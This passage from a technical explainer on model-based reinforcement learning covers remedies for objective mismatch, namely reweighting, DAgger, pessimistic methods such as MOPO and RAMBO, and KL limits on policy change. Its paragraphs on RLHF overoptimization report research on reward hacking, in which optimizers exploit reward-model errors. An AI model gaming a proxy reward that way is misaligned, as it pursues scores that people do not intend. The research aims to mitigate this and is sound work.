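Weights computed from derivatives are reliable only for small errors. Suppose a robot puts a cup down 2 cm from the edge of a shelf, and the outcome is worth 10 if the cup lands on the shelf and 0 if it doesn't. At the true landing point, the derivative of this value with respect to position is zero, so errors in the predicted position get no weight. An error of 1 cm does no harm, but an error of 3 cm may lead the model to predict a fall that wouldn't happen, and the planner will then reject a good movement.

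For a smooth value function, Voelcker and colleagues bound the part that the expansion leaves out by

$$\tfrac{M}{2}\,\lVert e \rVert^2$$

where $e$ is the prediction error and $M$ depends on the curvature of the value function. With $M = 2$, an error of 0.1 leaves out at most 0.01, and an error of 3 leaves out up to 9. At a jump, no finite $M$ exists. A neural network can only imitate a jump with a very steep slope, which gives a few recorded steps enormous weights. This may be one reason why the weights varied so much on the Ant.

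Averaging the value over random errors gives more useful weights. If the cup's position varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average value has a slope of about 1.2 per centimeter at the true landing point. With a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the slope is only about 0.003, so the noise has to be about as large as the model's actual errors. Shah and colleagues' locally optimized decision losses use the same idea, but they require thousands of solver runs.

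### New tasks and wrong goals

Weighting makes most sense for a component with one stable use, because the weights suit the task they came from. In the last section's example, the value function's gradient was (10, 0.1), and an error of 3 in the second number changed the value by 0.3. If engineers give the robot a new task whose gradient is (0.1, 10), the same error changes the value by 30. They then have to retrain the model, which they can do only if they kept the original data. A model trained on plain prediction error would not need retraining, though it might have done less well on the first task.

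Reweighting can also fail because the task objective itself is wrong. Voelcker and colleagues limit their proposal to cases where the reward captures what the designers intend. The delivery company, for example, cares about fuel but minimizes driving time. If Route A takes 20 minutes and 5 liters, and Route B takes 22 minutes and 3 liters, a forecaster that wrongly ranks B as faster saves 2 liters. A loss that weights errors by their effect on driving time would correct the ranking and increase fuel use. It would also give hills no weight beyond their effect on speed, making the forecaster less useful for explaining fuel use.

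### Fresh data from the current policy

Reweighting can only change the emphasis on data already collected. In the earlier cart-pole example, 10% of the 1,000 recorded steps were at steep tilts, but the current policy spent 40% of its time there. Reweighting corrects the proportions but reduces the effective sample size to 500, and it could not help if the recordings contained no steep tilts. If the engineer instead runs the current policy for another 1,000 steps, about 400 of them will be at steep tilts.

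DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", turns this into a procedure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011 for systems that learn by imitating an expert, and *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adapted it to dynamics models. In each round the system runs its current policy, adds the new steps to all the old ones and refits the model:

$$\hat M_{n+1} = \arg\min_{M} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(M)$$

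Here $L_i$ is the prediction loss on the data from round $i$. In the version for dynamics models, half of each round's data comes from a separate exploratory source, which can reveal good options that the policy avoids.

Ross and colleagues tested the original version of DAgger on a racing video game. A learner trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track, however many laps it saw, because the expert never showed it how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the expert labeled the situations the learner got into, and after 15 rounds the learner no longer fell off.

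Byrd and Lipton's experiments also suggest that changing the training data can affect a network's predictions even when reweighting doesn't. Removing part of one class from the training set clearly shifted predictions toward the other class, and reweighting to correct for the imbalance did not reverse the shift.

Collecting fresh data requires real-world trials with a policy that may still be bad, which can be slow with a robot and unacceptable with a patient. The newest data also make up a shrinking share of the total. After ten rounds of equal size, the latest policy accounts for only a tenth of the steps, so a small model may still fit data from the older policies better. Engineers can combine fresh data with weights that shift training toward the current policy, as PDML does.

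### Pessimism about uncertain predictions

When a system has to learn from fixed recordings, it can instead avoid situations that the model knows little about. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the policy inside the learned model on a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The term $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's uncertainty. MOPO trains several networks and sets $u$ to the largest spread that any of them predicts for the next state. If $u$ were an upper bound on the model's error, and $\lambda$ were large enough, the return in the model would never exceed the real return, so a policy could not gain by exploiting the model's mistakes.

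The optimizer's-curse example shows how the penalty works and its drawback. Ten uncertain options are each worth 0, the component's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 1, and a safe option is worth exactly 1. The last column replaces the ten options with a single uncertain one worth 2.

| Penalty | Wrong choice with ten options worth 0 | Wrong choice with one option worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
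| 0 | 82% | 16% |
| 1 | 21% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 84% |

A large penalty on uncertain options almost eliminates the mistake of choosing a bad one, but it makes the system miss a better option most of the time. The right size depends on how often uncertain options are good, which the recordings may not show.

In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk at an angle from recordings of a robot that had learned to walk straight ahead. MOPO scored about 2,500, more than the best recorded attempt. MBPO, the method it builds on, lacks MOPO's penalty and scored almost nothing.

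The estimate $u$ can itself be wrong, because networks that share a blind spot may all be confident. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, does without it. It trains the model against the policy by minimizing

$$\lambda\, V^{\pi}_{\hat M} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\left[\log \hat M(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

The second term keeps the model accurate on the recorded steps. Where there are no recordings, only the first term applies, so the model learns to predict bad outcomes. This objective mismatch is deliberate because the resulting errors protect the policy. Training the model and policy against each other takes more care than fitting a model once. RAMBO achieved the best overall score among the methods compared on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, though methods without a dynamics model did better in mazes.

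Pessimism and weights can work together, as they do in AMPL, and MOPO was among the offline methods that AMPL outperformed.

Wei and colleagues also describe the Latent Aligned Model, which leaves the dynamics model closer to an ordinary predictor and instead lowers the policy's reward for steps where the model's predicted latent state differs from the one computed from the real observation. With a fifth of the usual experience, the method significantly outperformed a leading model-free method on five simulated robots. Its value estimates were consistently too low, as expected from a pessimistic method. Wei and colleagues think its model is probably less tied to one task than the models of related methods, and so easier to reuse.

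In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimized against the lowest of their scores. With best-of-N sampling, this practically eliminated overoptimization, as measured by a gold reward model. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share some errors. When all of them overrate an output, even the lowest score is too high.

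### Limits on policy change

The simulation lemma suggests another remedy, which is to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. The policy training then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\hat M}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta$$

The guarantee requires a very small $\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 20. Keeping the lemma's policy-change term below 2 requires a $\delta$ of about 0.00006. A policy that pushes the cart left half the time could then increase that share only to 50.6%. If the system collected fresh data after every change, it would need about 120 rounds to reach 99%.

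Engineers use looser limits in practice. The training method TRPO usually allows an average KL divergence of about 0.01 per update, which lets the same policy move from 50% to 57% in one update and reach 99% in about ten. The lemma guarantees very little at that setting.

With fixed recordings there are no further rounds, so the limit also caps the total improvement. If the recorded policy was poor, the new one will stay close to it. Wei and colleagues add that enforcing the limit requires knowing what the recorded policy would do in every state, which is difficult when the recordings come from many policies or from an unknown one.

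In RLHF, a KL penalty plays the same role. In overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, so its benefit was much like that of stopping early. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings. Such a limit restricts how far the optimizer can exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not direct the optimizer toward better responses. It also gives some protection when the stated goal is wrong, because the system cannot pursue that goal very far.

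### The remedies compared

In the table, "downstream loss" covers both training on the cost of decisions and training on predicted values. Training on predicted values needs the variance correction of Voelcker and colleagues when the model's predictions are random draws.

| | Reweighting | Downstream loss | Fresh data | Pessimism | Limit on policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misallocated capacity | Moves capacity to relevant quantities if the weights are right | Does the same without separate weights | Little effect, because the loss keeps its priorities | Cannot restore missing information | No effect |
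| Unequal consequences | Reduces costly errors, but can miss jumps | Can account for large errors and jumps | Helps if costly situations become more common in the data | Avoids costly situations only where the model is uncertain | Little effect |
| Selection by the optimizer | Little direct effect | Helps if training includes the optimizer's choice | Exposes overrated options once the system tries them | Lowers the scores of uncertain options | Leaves fewer overrated options within reach |
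| Shift and compounding | Helps with shift where recordings exist | Helps only where training covers the new situations | Corrects shift, but compounding remains | Discourages leaving the recorded region | Keeps the system near the recorded region |
| Main cost | Fewer effective samples; a component tied to one task | Solver runs or unstable training | Real-world trials | Missed opportunities | Slow or capped improvement |
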